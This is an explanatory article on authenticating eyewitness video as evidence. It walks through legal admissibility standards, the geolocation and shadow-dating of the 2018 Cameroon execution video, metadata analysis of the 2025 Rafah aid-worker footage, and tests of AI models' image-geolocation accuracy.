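# Authenticating eyewitness video for courts, investigators and human rights work

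## What it means to authenticate an eyewitness video

Eyewitness video is footage recorded by someone present at an event, usually on a phone. Lawyers often call it user-generated evidence, a broader term that covers photographs and audio too. Prosecutors use it in war crimes cases, litigants use it in ordinary courts, and human rights organisations base published findings on it. In November 2023 a French court issued an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, over chemical attacks on civilians. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht list that case in *Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes* among recent ones that drew on user-generated evidence, along with prosecutions in Finland, Germany and Sweden.

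About 80 percent of U.S. criminal cases included video evidence as of 2016, according to a federal estimate in the Department of Justice's *Video Evidence* (2016), a primer for prosecutors. *Video's Day in Court*, published in November 2025 by the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, repeats the figure. The estimate is now ten years old. It also counts surveillance and police cameras, so the share of cases with a bystander's phone footage is presumably a good deal smaller. The university's press release for the report, *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025), gives the figure as "more than 80%" of all court cases, which goes beyond the estimate.

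### Where the footage comes from

Eyewitness video comes from bystanders, victims, medics, activists who set out to document abuses, and soldiers who film their own side's actions. It reaches investigators by three main routes.

Much eyewitness video is already online. The standard guide to working with such material is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It defines open source information as whatever any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. Other footage arrives privately, from the person who filmed it or from someone who passed it on. OHCHR counts this as closed source information, even if an investigator found the person through a public post and wrote to ask for it. Investigators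 also find footage on devices, such as a phone that police seized or a family recovered.

How a video reaches an investigator affects what information comes with it. A file taken straight from a phone may still contain metadata such as the recording time, device model and coordinates. Social media platforms re-encode uploaded videos and often remove this metadata.

An investigator who finds a clip online often cannot tell who filmed it. Accounts are anonymous or pseudonymous, and the uploader may not have been there. The clip may also have passed through emails and private messaging groups before it became public, so OHCHR advises investigators to write "first copy found online" and not "first copy online". Investigators are looking for the clip's provenance, meaning its origin and what people have done to it since, and only part of that history is on the public internet.

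The most natural way to prove a video is to have the person who shot it testify, but often they can't. Some filmers die in the event they record, and others have good reason to stay hidden. The Visual Evidence Lab relays a warning from human rights experts that tools for proving a video's origin can endanger activists, whistleblowers and witnesses if they reveal who held the camera. According to OHCHR, knowing who made an item helps, but there are other ways to authenticate it.

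International investigators have little choice but to rely on eyewitness video. They often start work long after the events, most have no police powers where the events happened, and the government may refuse them entry. The footage can also disappear before they save it, because the graphic footage that is most valuable as evidence is also among the most likely to break a platform's rules and be removed.

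### Four questions about one file

People ask whether a video is real as if that were one question. It is at least four:

1. Is the file unaltered?
2. Is it a recording of a real event?
3. Is it the event that someone claims it is?
4. Does it prove what someone alleges?

Unaltered footage is presented with a false description more often than one might expect. In August 2015, a warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China, was caught on video. Years later, after reports of US strikes on the Iranian city of Bushehr, a post with more than 1,500 likes presented the Tianjin footage as the aftermath of an American airstrike there. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, identified the footage in *Old clip of warehouse explosion in China shared as US airstrike*, and had already seen the same explosion presented as if it had happened in Ukraine and in Tel Aviv. Because the falsehood is in the caption,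 an unaltered copy from the phone that filmed the explosion would be just as misleading, and a forensic examiner would find no signs of editing or AI in it.

Proof that an event took place does not authenticate a video said to show it. The United States struck Venezuela on 3 January 2026, and verified footage of explosions in Caracas exists. But Full Fact found in *A video shared with claims about US military strikes on Venezuela* that one of the clips circulating with the news showed Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli airbase in October 2024. Anyone who relied on that clip would have been right that the strikes happened, but the clip was not evidence of them.

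News organisations also mistake old footage for new. In *Old Visuals Viral As Afghanistan's Retaliatory Attacks On Pakistan*, Alphonso (2026) traced a video of heavy gunfire back to at least 2021. Several news outlets, including Reuters, had used it as footage of border clashes on 26 February 2026. One earlier copy is enough to disprove a claimed date, regardless of where the clip came from. Establishing what a clip depicts takes far more work, chiefly geolocation (matching visible features to maps and satellite images) and chronolocation (dating the scene from clues such as shadows and weather).

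A label can also wrongly mark real footage as AI-generated. In 2026 an Instagram post presented a clip of a crowd on a hillside as a scene from the war in the Middle East. The Australian news agency AAP reported in *Unrelated clips misrepresented as Middle East war scenes* that the clip showed people in Nepal gathering a rare medicinal fungus in 2025. A TikTok copy carried a label from its creator marking it as AI-generated, but the news agency AFP found the footage authentic after the person who first posted it vouched for it and shared the location. If AFP was right, a viewer who trusted the label would have rejected a real recording. Someone who distrusted the label could still have believed the post's false claim that the clip showed the war.

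Investigators also guard against alteration with a hash, a short value that software computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the file since it was first hashed, but they don't show what happened to it before then. OHCHR notes that archivists use "authenticity" in this narrow sense, for an item unchanged since its collection, and that lawyers use it differently. An AI-generated clip is therefore authentic in the archivist's sense if it hasn't changed since an investigator downloaded and hashed it.

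An altered file may still be good evidence. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, recounts a dispute from *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* at the European Court of Human Rights. Investigators had used a photograph of a Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, to place him and his unit at Pavlovka, a site of artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. One version of the picture showed a tank number in the background and another did not, and Russia alleged manipulation. Tarasov had replaced the original on his profile with the version that lacked the number. The edit had no bearing on where he was. The judges held that Russia's references to "potential" fakery fell well short of establishing fabrication.

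Generative tools make it even harder to classify a recording as real or fake, because it can now be partly real. Just Security gives the examples of genuine pictures with a fake soundtrack and real footage in which software has added or removed an object.

Even if the file is intact, the event happened, and investigators have established the place and date, the video may not prove the allegation. International prosecutors distinguish crime-based evidence, which shows that a crime took place, from linkage evidence, which ties a particular accused to it. Footage of soldiers shooting prisoners is strong crime-based evidence, but it may show nothing about the general who ordered the shooting or failed to stop it. Similarly, a recording of a confession can be genuine even if the confession is false.

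Viewers also read more into pictures than is there, even when nothing is wrong with the footage. The Visual Evidence Lab reviews experiments in which slow motion made an act look more deliberate, and in which jurors judged a police officer's conduct differently depending on whether they watched body camera or dashboard camera footage.

### What a court has to decide

Verification means establishing where, when and by whom a video was made and what it shows. OHCHR divides this work into analysis of the source, the file and the content, and tells investigators to compare the three for consistency. Authentication means showing a court that an item is what the party offering it (the proponent) says it is. An investigator can verify a clip but fail to authenticate it, for instance because they kept no chain of custody, the record of who held it and when.

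Admissibility is whether a court may consider an item at all, and weight is how much the item counts once it is admitted. Weight depends heavily on whether other evidence supports or contradicts the item.

In US federal courts the threshold for authentication is low. Under Rule 901(a), as it stands in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), a party offering an item needs evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is "what the proponent claims it is". The first example in the rule is testimony from a witness with knowledge, such as a person who was on the street corner, watches the video and says that it shows what happened. The evidence needed depends on what the party claims. A party who offers the Tianjin clip as a picture of a big explosion needs very little evidence, while one who offers it as an airstrike on Bushehr needs evidence of the place,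 the date and the cause.

For most other preliminary questions, the federal standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the judge must find the fact more likely than not. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that works on amendments to the federal rules, compares the two standards in a memorandum. They differ mainly in whether the judge or the jury decides if the fact is true. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that a judge applying the lower standard looks at all the evidence and asks whether a jury could reasonably find the fact by a preponderance, without weighing credibility or deciding whether the fact is true.

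Suppose one witness swears that a video shows the street fight at issue, another swears that it shows a different night, and the judge thinks the first witness is 40 percent likely to be right. The judge would exclude the video under a preponderance standard but admit it under Rule 901(a), as long as a reasonable juror could believe the first witness. The second witness could then try to persuade the jury. Judges sometimes confuse the two standards. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), a trial judge excluded a defendant's birth certificate after finding the government's witnesses credible, and the appeals court held that the judge was wrong to weigh their credibility.

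Both standards can even apply to a single recording. When prosecutors offer what they say are a defendant's own words and the defendant denies saying them, one federal appeals court has let the jury decide once prosecutors make a preliminary showing. Another has required the government to prove to the judge, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the defendant made the statement.

Where professional judges decide the facts, they sort strong evidence from weak later, after admitting it. According to OHCHR, international criminal courts generally have a lower bar for admissibility than some national courts. Their judges consider an item's relevance, its probative value (whether it helps to prove a disputed fact), and how that value compares with any prejudice to a fair trial. They may often admit a document or video whose author is unknown, and without a witness to introduce it, if the party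 offering it can show clearly where it fits in the case. International tribunals and civil-law countries have no general ban on hearsay, which US courts exclude unless an exception applies, but their judges tend to give it little weight.

The international approach is more lenient about admitting video, but not obviously more lenient overall. An international judge can admit a doubtful clip and later give it almost no weight, while an American judge who admits one leaves it to jurors, who will probably never explain how they weighed it. Sloppy collection counts against a video in both systems, but in the international one the effect may not be visible until the judgment.

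### Two errors and who pays for them

A court or an investigator can go wrong by accepting a fabricated video or by rejecting a genuine one. Accepting a fake first harms the person it incriminates, who may lose a case or go to prison over something that never happened. It also harms the institution that accepted it. Just Security warns of "devastating effects" on the legitimacy of an investigation or trial that relies on a deepfake, and for a small human rights group, one such mistake can discredit years of careful work.

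Rejecting a genuine video mostly hurts victims, who may have no other proof, and whoever took a risk to film it. It can also hurt defendants, because a bystander's clip may be the only evidence that contradicts a police report. A court that distrusts phone footage in general will distrust that clip too.

Precautions against admitting forged videos tend to increase the risk of excluding genuine ones, and vice versa. In *Matter of M.S.*, which New York's highest court decided by 4 to 3 in February 2026, the exhibits were videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority held that nobody had properly authenticated them. It pointed to the technical skills of a person who had held the files, and reasoned that furniture matching the real room proved little, because forgers build on real details. The dissenters replied that any litigant could now say "deepfake", with no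 evidence, and force the other side to disprove it. The ruling kept a forgery out of a family court if the videos were fabricated, but it deprived a child of evidence of a crime if they were genuine. The majority's point about furniture is fair as far as it goes, but it applies to nearly every video in which someone recognises a place.

It is also easier to suggest that a video might be fake than to rebut the suggestion, which may take an expert. The Visual Evidence Lab expects that jurors who hear the accusation often enough will start to demand more proof for everything, which would lengthen trials and burden poorer parties most.

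Jenkins and colleagues suggest that dismissing real footage may be the more dangerous error, and Sandra Ristovska, who directs the Colorado lab, is also more worried about it at present. Their concern is the liar's dividend, the benefit that people caught on genuine recordings get from public knowledge that fakes exist. This effect is still partly a hypothesis. Just Security reports that researchers on the same project as Jenkins and colleagues reviewed case law from international and domestic courts and found that opponents attack user-generated evidence in many ways, but rarely by suggesting that AI made it. Reported cases are a poor place to look for dismissals of real footage, though, because they omit videos that investigators quietly drop or lawyers are afraid to offer.

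## Cameroon, 2015: finding the place and date of a killing from the footage

A phone video that spread across social media on 10 July 2018 shows men in army clothing leading two women and two small children down a dirt road. One child is a baby tied to a woman's back. The men blindfold their captives, force them to the ground and shoot them. Late on 11 July, Cameroon's government spokesman, Issa Tchiroma Bakary, called the video a "horrible forgery" and "fake news" but announced a presidential inquiry in the same statement, according to AFP's *Cameroon to probe 'army atrocities' video* (2018).

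The video was genuine, so Tchiroma was asking the public to reject a real recording. The government maintained its denial for a month, even though no AI system in 2018 could have generated such a scene. According to BBC News' *Cameroon soldiers jailed for killing women and children*, Tchiroma said that the killing took place in Mali and that soldiers in that part of Cameroon did not wear such uniforms. Investigators can check specific claims like these, but not a bare assertion that a video is fake.

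Amnesty International responded within two days. Its press release of 12 July, *Cameroon* (2018), set out early evidence that the gunmen were Cameroonian soldiers, but Amnesty could not yet date the killing. BBC Africa Eye, then a new investigative unit, spent most of three months on the video and published *Anatomy of a Killing* on 24 September 2018, as a film and a Twitter thread. The team included BBC journalists and volunteers such as Benjamin Strick, a web developer who told the journalism site Poynter that he did this work for free. The series producer, Daniel Adamson, says in *How to get started with open-source investigations* that the team stuck to three basic journalistic questions: where did the killing happen, when, and who was responsible?

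### Where it happened

To geolocate a clip, an investigator first goes through it frame by frame and lists lasting features that should be visible from above or to a later visitor, such as ridge lines, stream beds, forks in a road, buildings, terraces and large single trees. People, vehicles and clouds go on a separate list because they may help date the clip but not match it to a map. In the Cameroon video, the most useful features were a mountain range in the background and a cluster of buildings near the road. Amnesty also noted terraced fields, the type of rock, and a low shrub known locally as tchaski.

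The next step is to narrow the location to an area small enough to search. Some social media users thought the scene was in Mali, and others thought it was in northwest Cameroon. Amnesty used the terraces and vegetation to propose Mayo Tsanaga, an area of Cameroon's Far North region. Africa Eye's team had been searching for the ridge on Google Earth when they received a tip to look near Zelevet, a small town close to the Nigerian border.

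The tip saved a great deal of searching, but it did not have to be reliable. Investigators can get a candidate location from a rumour, a caption or a guess without weakening their conclusion, as long as the footage proves a good match for the place. A tip can bias that comparison, though, because people who have been told where to look tend to see the resemblance they expect.

Matching depends on how features are positioned relative to each other. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, gives the example of a tree, a lamppost and a fence, whose arrangement can be distinctive even though none of them is distinctive alone. If a tree in the clip stands directly below a notch in the ridge behind it, the camera must have been on the straight line that runs from the notch through the tree. A house corner that lines up with a particular summit gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two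 lines cross. From that point, the investigator can predict the left-to-right order and spacing in which every other fixed object should appear. The zoom of the lens is usually unknown, but it stretches all the spacings by roughly the same factor, so their proportions can still be compared.

Africa Eye's team matched the ridge line to the terrain of northern Cameroon. They then slowed the video down and compared smaller details with satellite images from Sentinel Hub, an online image service. This put the killing on a track just outside the village of Krawa Mafa. Most reports give the location as Zelevet, which is close but not precise enough for anyone else to find the spot.

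After finding a match, the investigator should try to disprove it. A fixed object that is missing, or on the wrong side of the road, counts for more than several vague resemblances. The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as a new wall or a felled tree, but the investigator has to show that it applies. It also helps to test the next most likely locations with the same care, because a ridge that fits well at Krawa Mafa is weaker evidence if three other ridges in the district fit nearly as well.

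The last step is to record the result so that a stranger can repeat the work: the coordinates, the camera's direction, marked-up frames beside marked-up satellite images, the source and date of each image, and anything that did not fit. In another case from Cameroon, in November 2018, the journalist Emmanuel Freudenthal asked open-source analysts to help locate a video of burnt buildings, which he had a hint was filmed in the town of Kumbo. Strick posted the search as a numbered thread, and *Geolocation of Infrastructure Destruction in Cameroon* (2018), from the open-source investigative group Bellingcat, presented it as a case study. A reader who doubts the result can open the same images and look for a mistake, much as an opposing expert in court would.

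Even a good match between the footage and a real place doesn't rule out a generated video, because someone can make one from a photograph of that place. Investigators suspected this of a 2025 clip of Evin Prison in Tehran.

### The year, from buildings

Once investigators know where the video was filmed, they can use changes at the site to date it. If the video shows a wall that had not yet been built in one satellite image and was gone in a later one, it was filmed between the dates of those images. Other changes to buildings, fields or paths can narrow the range. How much they narrow it depends on how often a satellite took a usable picture, and in a remote rural area the gaps can last for months.

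Africa Eye first dated the killing from changes in the buildings at the site. According to the team's thread, the shadows were consistent with that date, and the team then used them to narrow it to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The sun follows almost the same path every year, so shadows could not have shown that the year was 2015. The year must have come from the buildings.

### The season, from shadows

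A shadow's length depends on the sun's elevation, meaning its angle above the horizon. If *e* is the elevation, then for an upright object on level ground:

tan *e* = object height / shadow length

If a man 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow of 1.2 metres, the ratio of height to shadow is 1.5, which puts the sun 56.3 degrees above the horizon. The investigator doesn't need to know the man's real height, because the angle depends only on the ratio.

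A second formula connects elevation to the date and the time of day:

sin *e* = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon. It is zero at the equinoxes and varies between about 23.4 degrees north in June and 23.4 degrees south in December, so it can be used in place of the date. The hour angle is the time before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest, expressed as an angle at 15 degrees per hour.

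The killing took place at about 11 degrees north. At the equinox the first term is zero, so the cosine of the hour angle is 0.832 / 0.982, or 0.848, and the hour angle is 32 degrees, about 2 hours 8 minutes from solar noon. With a declination of +10 degrees, which the sun reaches nearly four weeks later, in mid April, the same shadow falls about 2 hours 17 minutes from noon, a difference of nine minutes.

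The length of a shadow therefore does little to narrow down the date, even if the investigator knows the exact time. It is also hard to measure accurately, because people slouch, tracks slope, and a phone held at chest height foreshortens whatever lies on the ground. If the shadow was really 1.32 metres long, an error of 12 centimetres, the time calculated for the equinox shifts by 11 minutes. That is more than the difference in calculated time between 20 March and the middle of April.

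The direction of the shadow is much more informative. For the same 56.3-degree sun on a morning at 11 degrees north, the figures are:

| Declination | Dates (approximate) | Time before solar noon | Sun's bearing from north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20 March, 23 September | 2 h 8 min | 107° |
| +6° | 5 April, 7 September | 2 h 15 min | 96° |
| +10° | 16 April, 27 August | 2 h 17 min | 88° |

The bearing moves by 19 degrees while the time barely changes. With both the length and the bearing, the investigator doesn't need a clock at all, because a third formula leaves out the hour angle:

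sin(declination) = sin(latitude) × sin *e* + cos(latitude) × cos *e* × cos(bearing)

In this example, misjudging the bearing by 5 degrees shifts the date by roughly a week, while the 12-centimetre error in the shadow shifts it by only about two days. Africa Eye's 16-day window is about what one would expect from careful work with a shaky phone video, and a claim to have found the exact day from shadows alone would deserve suspicion.

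To read a bearing from a video, an investigator needs something in the frame whose true direction is known. In the Cameroon footage, the soldiers' shadows fall across the track, and a satellite image shows which way the track runs. This only works after someone has geolocated the clip, and if the location is wrong, the date will be wrong too. The team did the calculations with SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's position for any place, date and hour.

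The sun's declination changes by about 0.4 degrees a day around the equinoxes but by less than two degrees in three weeks near the solstices, so shadow dating works best in March and September and worst in June and December. The Cameroon footage was filmed near an equinox, which made it easier to date.

The table lists two dates in every row because the sun passes each declination twice a year, once moving north and once moving south. The shadows that fit 20 March to 5 April 2015 fit 7 to 23 September equally well, so the investigator needs evidence beyond the three formulas to choose between them. In Cameroon's Far North the rains run roughly from June to September, so hillsides are green and crops are standing in mid September, while late March is near the end of a long dry season. The road in the video is dusty, which fits March. Foliage, the level of a stream, a dated poster or a date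 range from satellite images could also distinguish the two periods.

A trustworthy clock reading could also help, once converted to solar time. *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (2018) gives the two corrections needed. The first is four minutes for each degree of longitude between the place and the meridian that sets its time zone. The second, the equation of time, allows for the sun running ahead of or behind a steady clock over the year. The equation of time differs by about 15 minutes between the March and September equinoxes, so investigators with an accurate clock reading could in principle tell the two apart.

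The same paper also reverses the calculation to catch false claims. It computes where the sun should have been at the time and place recorded in a photo's metadata, and compares this with the sun position estimated from a shadow. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a 2018 system of this kind flagged 91.5 percent of falsified photographs. The check is valuable because people who attach a false date to a real photograph rarely think about the shadows. It can't catch a false date when the sun was in nearly the same position, such as the same day in another year.

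### Who the gunmen were

Amnesty started with the weapons. Its analysts identified the rifle used in the execution as a Galil, which is rare in sub-Saharan Africa, and reported that the only force in the area carrying it was a small part of the Cameroonian army. Africa Eye later identified the rifle as a Zastava M21, a Serbian weapon. The confusion is understandable because both designs descend from the Kalashnikov, but the argument from the Galil's rarity does not apply to the M21. A second execution video does link the M21 to the army, since it shows Cameroonian soldiers with the rifle. Amnesty International's *Cameroon*, a later release under the same title, places that video in another Far North village.

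The government treated the men's mixed uniforms as a sign that the video was fake. One man wore the regular army's standard tiger-stripe pattern, and the others wore black shirts with woodland-pattern trousers. Amnesty replied that soldiers in remote areas often dress this way, and pointed to videos it had already verified in which troops in the same region wore flip-flops and T-shirts. This is a good answer because it tests the government's claim against other footage from the same region.

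The men's clothing and guns supported the conclusion that they belonged to Cameroon's forces, but didn't show which unit they were from. Amnesty thought the outfits matched several, including regular infantry and an elite force called the Rapid Intervention Battalion. A week later, sources close to the army said the first three men arrested came from the air force and had been deployed at the village of Mabass, as AFP's *Four Cameroon troops held over summary execution video* (2018) reports. Uniforms can also be stolen, and some people suggested at the time that the gunmen were fighters from the Islamist group Boko Haram in disguise.

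On the soundtrack, the man filming calls one soldier "Cobra" and another "Tchotcho", and mentions their ranks. Africa Eye searched Facebook and named three gunmen, Cyriaque Bityala, Barnabas Donossou and a lance corporal called Tsanga. All three were on the government's list of arrested soldiers, but the minister had published that list in a communiqué on 10 August, more than six weeks before the film came out. World Echoes' *Biya orders arrest of Military Officials on Human Rights Buse* (2018) reproduces the communiqué. Poynter says that the team compared its results with the list. The match is strong corroboration if the team found the names before it saw the list, but much weaker if the list guided the search.

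### Arrests and sentences

The arrests came before the film, so it did not lead to them. AFP reported four soldiers in custody by 19 July, and the government announced seven arrests on 10 August. Another execution video surfaced that day, according to Amnesty International's *Digitally dissecting atrocities* (2018). An update to BBC News' *Cameroon*, the broadcaster's page on the film, reports that the communications minister finally acknowledged that Cameroonian soldiers had carried out the killings. This is probably the best outside confirmation of the investigation, since the government had strong reason to deny the soldiers' involvement.

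The United States, which had authorised about $200 million in security aid to Cameroon since 2015, neither denied nor accepted the footage. In July a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not confirm that the video was authentic. When The Intercept (2018) asked again after *Anatomy of a Killing* appeared, the spokesperson replied that "nothing has changed recently". An institution can hold this position indefinitely because it never has to say what evidence would be enough.

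The seven soldiers went on trial in August 2019 before a military court in Yaoundé, the capital, on charges that included joint participation in murder. On 17 August 2020 the court found five of them guilty. It acquitted the other two, who appear in the video, finding that they had watched while others killed. On 21 September it sentenced four of the convicted men to 10 years in prison and the fifth to two years.

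*Zeleved summary execution* (2020), by the Cameroonian fact-checking site Stopblablacam, breaks down the convictions. Three of the men sentenced to 10 years were convicted of murder, and their names match the three Africa Eye had given, allowing for differences in spelling. The fourth, a captain, was convicted of complicity. The private who had held the phone received the shorter sentence, for violating orders rather than murder. BBC News describes his offence as filming and sharing the footage. The person best placed to authenticate the video in court was therefore a defendant, as will often be true when perpetrators film their own crimes.

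There is no basis for treating the verdict as a court's endorsement of open-source methods, because the judges sat in closed session and the authorities published no reasoning. Human Rights Watch (2020) quotes a lawyer with access to the case file who did not know which evidence the court had taken into account. The judges may have relied on the video, on confessions, on the army's own records of who was posted where, or on all of these. It is not known whether anyone showed them the evidence from the ridge line and the shadows, or what they thought of it.

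### Whether an AI model could do it faster

Volunteers and journalists spent months on this case. Whether an AI model could have found the place in minutes depends on how well such models locate images, which Bellingcat has tested repeatedly. In June 2025 it gave 20 models 25 of its staff's holiday photos and compared the results with those of Google Lens, an image search tool. The photos came from every continent and ranged from city streets to open countryside. According to The Map Room's summary, *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few of OpenAI's ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens, and the rest of the models did worse.

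Bellingcat repeated the exercise two months later with 24 models and 20 of the photos, leaving out five it had since published. Testers scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for a correct and specific place such as a neighbourhood or a trail. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that Google's AI Mode came first, ahead of the June winner, o4-mini-high. OpenAI's newer GPT-5 was worse at the task than o4-mini-high. On a photo of a street with skyscrapers, o4-mini-high named the correct street, while GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country.

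A photo of the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes, shows how the errors happen. Many of the older models identified the country correctly but, because of the wheel, answered Scheveningen, a better-known resort that also has one. They didn't check for details that contradicted this answer, such as the fact that Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier. Only AI Mode identified Noordwijk. Most of the models invented something at some point, and even the best sometimes confidently gave a wrong place.

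A separate 2025 test in the Columbia Journalism Review found that models were better at identifying places than dates. In one case, Grok said a photo of flooding in Spain was taken in Venice. Mistakes about the place often led to mistakes about the date.

Those models are now more than a year old. The largest test from 2026, in the AI company Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), was designed to study how models might help people who want to track someone down. Models had to locate 6,000 geotagged photos from the sharing site Flickr without metadata, image search or other tools. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 kilometres and placed 23.7 percent of the photos within one kilometre. Claude Opus 5 had a median error of 181 kilometres. Top players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where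 a street scene is, had a median error of 151 kilometres in an earlier study, though they saw different pictures and could look around. The Ferris wheel error persists in weaker models. When shown a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, Opus 5 and another model, Sonnet 5, both settled on a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand.

An error of 37 kilometres is impressive for a single photo of anywhere on Earth. A circle of that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometres, which is a reasonable area for a patient person to search with Google Earth but too large to establish where the photo was taken. The models are therefore most useful to an investigator at the second step of the procedure, where a wrong suggestion only wastes time.

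They are much less reliable at checking a place that somebody has named. Zhang and Wang showed five models street-level photos and asked whether each was taken within 150 metres of a named place. The models accepted 37.7 percent of the false claims, and gave a confidence of 0.8 or higher for 83.8 percent of those errors. When the false place was 150 to 300 metres away, no model reached the conventional threshold for telling true claims from false ones.

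The results also show both of the errors that worry courts. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 93.5 percent of true claims but also 35.1 percent of false ones. Claude Opus 5 accepted only 13.1 percent of the false claims but rejected more than half of the true ones. An investigator who used Gemini to check locations would publish too many false ones, and one who used Opus would discard too much good footage.

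Zhang and Wang also tested the effect of a true but imprecise hint from the user, such as "I took this photo near" some landmark. At sites where the models usually could not place the photo unaided, their answers tended to be as far from the truth as the hint was, as would happen if they simply repeated it. Telling the models that the hint might be wrong improved their accuracy only where the picture held enough clues. Africa Eye's team also had a hint, the tip about Zelevet, but they checked it by matching the footage to the place. If a model's answer only repeats such a tip, an investigator could mistake it for independent confirmation.

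A correct location is of limited use unless others can check the reasons for it. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRC*, collected 800 written explanations from three elite GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, and scored models by how well their reasons matched the experts'. The experts scored about 57 out of 100 against each other, since two people can recognise the same country from different clues. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored about 44. A baseline model that was given the city but not the picture, and made up plausible reasons, scored 18, and some small open models did only slightly better. The larger models often named the right country. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 91 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the champion. But Talreja and colleagues found that models tend to produce an answer first and then reasons to fit it, sometimes citing details that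 are not in the image.

The scenes in these tests also favour the models. Zhang and Wang used the walkable centres of 30 tourist cities, and the GeoGuessr scenes come from places that Google's camera cars have driven through. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), a benchmark of ten models, found that accuracy falls in under-represented regions and depends heavily on urban settings and recognisable landmarks. The track outside Krawa Mafa has neither, and somebody had to locate it by comparing a ridge line with the terrain.

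## Rafah, 2025: a dead paramedic's phone video

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli troops killed 15 aid workers on a road at Tel al-Sultan, in Rafah in southern Gaza. Eight worked for the Palestine Red Crescent Society, six for Gaza's Civil Defence and one for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The troops had fired on a single ambulance shortly before 4 a.m. Other crews went to look for it, found it by the roadside, and came under fire as they got out of their vehicles. Refaat Radwan, a Red Crescent volunteer with these crews, was filming on his phone and kept recording for five and a half minutes after the first shot. A week later, rescue teams recovered his body from a mass grave near the road.

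Earshot and Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Executions of Palestinian Aid Workers and Efforts to Conceal Evidence* (2026) traces how the Israeli military's account changed. Earshot is a non-profit that analyses sound, and Forensic Architecture is a research agency at Goldsmiths, University of London. On 28 March the military acknowledged firing on ambulances and fire trucks, which it said had looked suspicious. Three days later military spokesman Nadav Shoshani wrote that the vehicles had advanced "without headlights or emergency signals". Munther Abed, who survived the attack on the first ambulance, told the BBC on 2 April that the emergency lights had been on.

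The video came out two days later. The New York Times' *Video shows aid workers killed in Gaza under gunfire barrage* describes a convoy of marked ambulances and a fire truck with headlights on and emergency lights flashing. On 5 April, a military official admitted that the statement about the lights was wrong. The lights were visible to anyone who watched the footage, and the admission came sooner than in Cameroon, where the government had held out for a month.

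The Times verified where and when the video was filmed, and found a satellite image from a few hours later showing the vehicles off the road and clustered together. An image from two days after that shows three bulldozers and an excavator beside disturbed earth. Bellingcat's *What Audio Analysis Reveals About Aid Workers Killed in Gaza* (2025) independently geolocated the video using two large concrete structures on the skyline.

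The copy the Times checked had passed through several hands. According to Michigan Public's *Palestinian medics say a video of Gaza rescue crews under fire refutes Israeli claims* (2025), the Red Crescent said it got the video from the dead man's family. It showed the video to the UN Security Council, and a senior UN diplomat gave the Times a copy. That version ran for nearly seven minutes. On 8 April the Red Crescent released about 20 minutes, which showed what came before the excerpt. An opposing lawyer would still ask who unlocked the phone, who copied the file and who cut it.

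### The data inside the file

A phone usually saves video as an MP4 file or in Apple's closely related QuickTime format. Most of the file is compressed picture and sound. A much smaller part holds the index a player needs, along with descriptive fields: the creation time, the length, often the make and model of the phone, and the coordinates if the owner lets the camera use location data. Phones and editing programs also arrange the file's internal blocks in different orders and use different compression settings, so an examiner can compare a doubtful file with a test recording from the same model of phone.

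The creation time causes the most trouble. The MP4 standard counts it in seconds from the start of 1904, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which was two hours behind Gaza that night. The first shots at the convoy came at 5:09 local time, or 3:09 UTC. Israel put its clocks forward five days later, so an analyst who applied the new offset by mistake would get 6:09. Some cameras write local time into the field meant for UTC, and software that added two hours to convert it would give 7:09.

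Devices also differ in whether they timestamp the start or the end of a recording. Radwan's long video began at 4:55. An analyst who mistook that for the end of a 20-minute file would place the first shots at about 4:49. The phone's clock can be wrong too. Most phones set themselves from the network, but one that has been offline may have drifted, one near a border may pick up a neighbouring country's time zone, and an owner can set any time. An investigator can correct a constant error by finding one event in the recording whose true time is known.

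Messaging apps, like social media platforms, often remove this information. WhatsApp normally compresses a clip and drops the location and device fields, but sending the clip as a document usually preserves the original file. Trimming a clip generally creates a new file, whose creation date may be the date of the cut. An investigator who wants the metadata therefore needs the phone or a direct copy of the file. The "date modified" that a computer displays can mislead, because it often shows only when someone last copied or saved the file.

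Platforms add some metadata that users can't edit. The number that identifies a post on X, for example, contains the time of posting in UTC. That morning, a military spokesman posted an evacuation order for Tel al-Sultan that designated the area a dangerous combat zone. The post's number converts to 06:31:56 UTC, or 8:31 in Gaza, more than three hours after the troops had opened fire on the convoy. Forensic Architecture's *The Massacre of Aid Workers in Tel al-Sultan* (2026), a web summary of the joint investigation, puts the gap at about two and a half hours, which is too short. It also cites metadata as confirmation that the road was open to aid workers without prior coordination. Metadata can show when the convoy was on the road, but whether any restriction applied at that hour depended on military orders.

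The fields inside a video file are easy to forge. Free programs such as ExifTool can change a date or a set of coordinates with one command, without altering the picture. A forger may change one date field and forget another, or leave the editing program's name in the file, but a careful forger can avoid these mistakes. Forgery is harder to hide if an app sealed the fields when the video was recorded, as one did in Congo in 2018.

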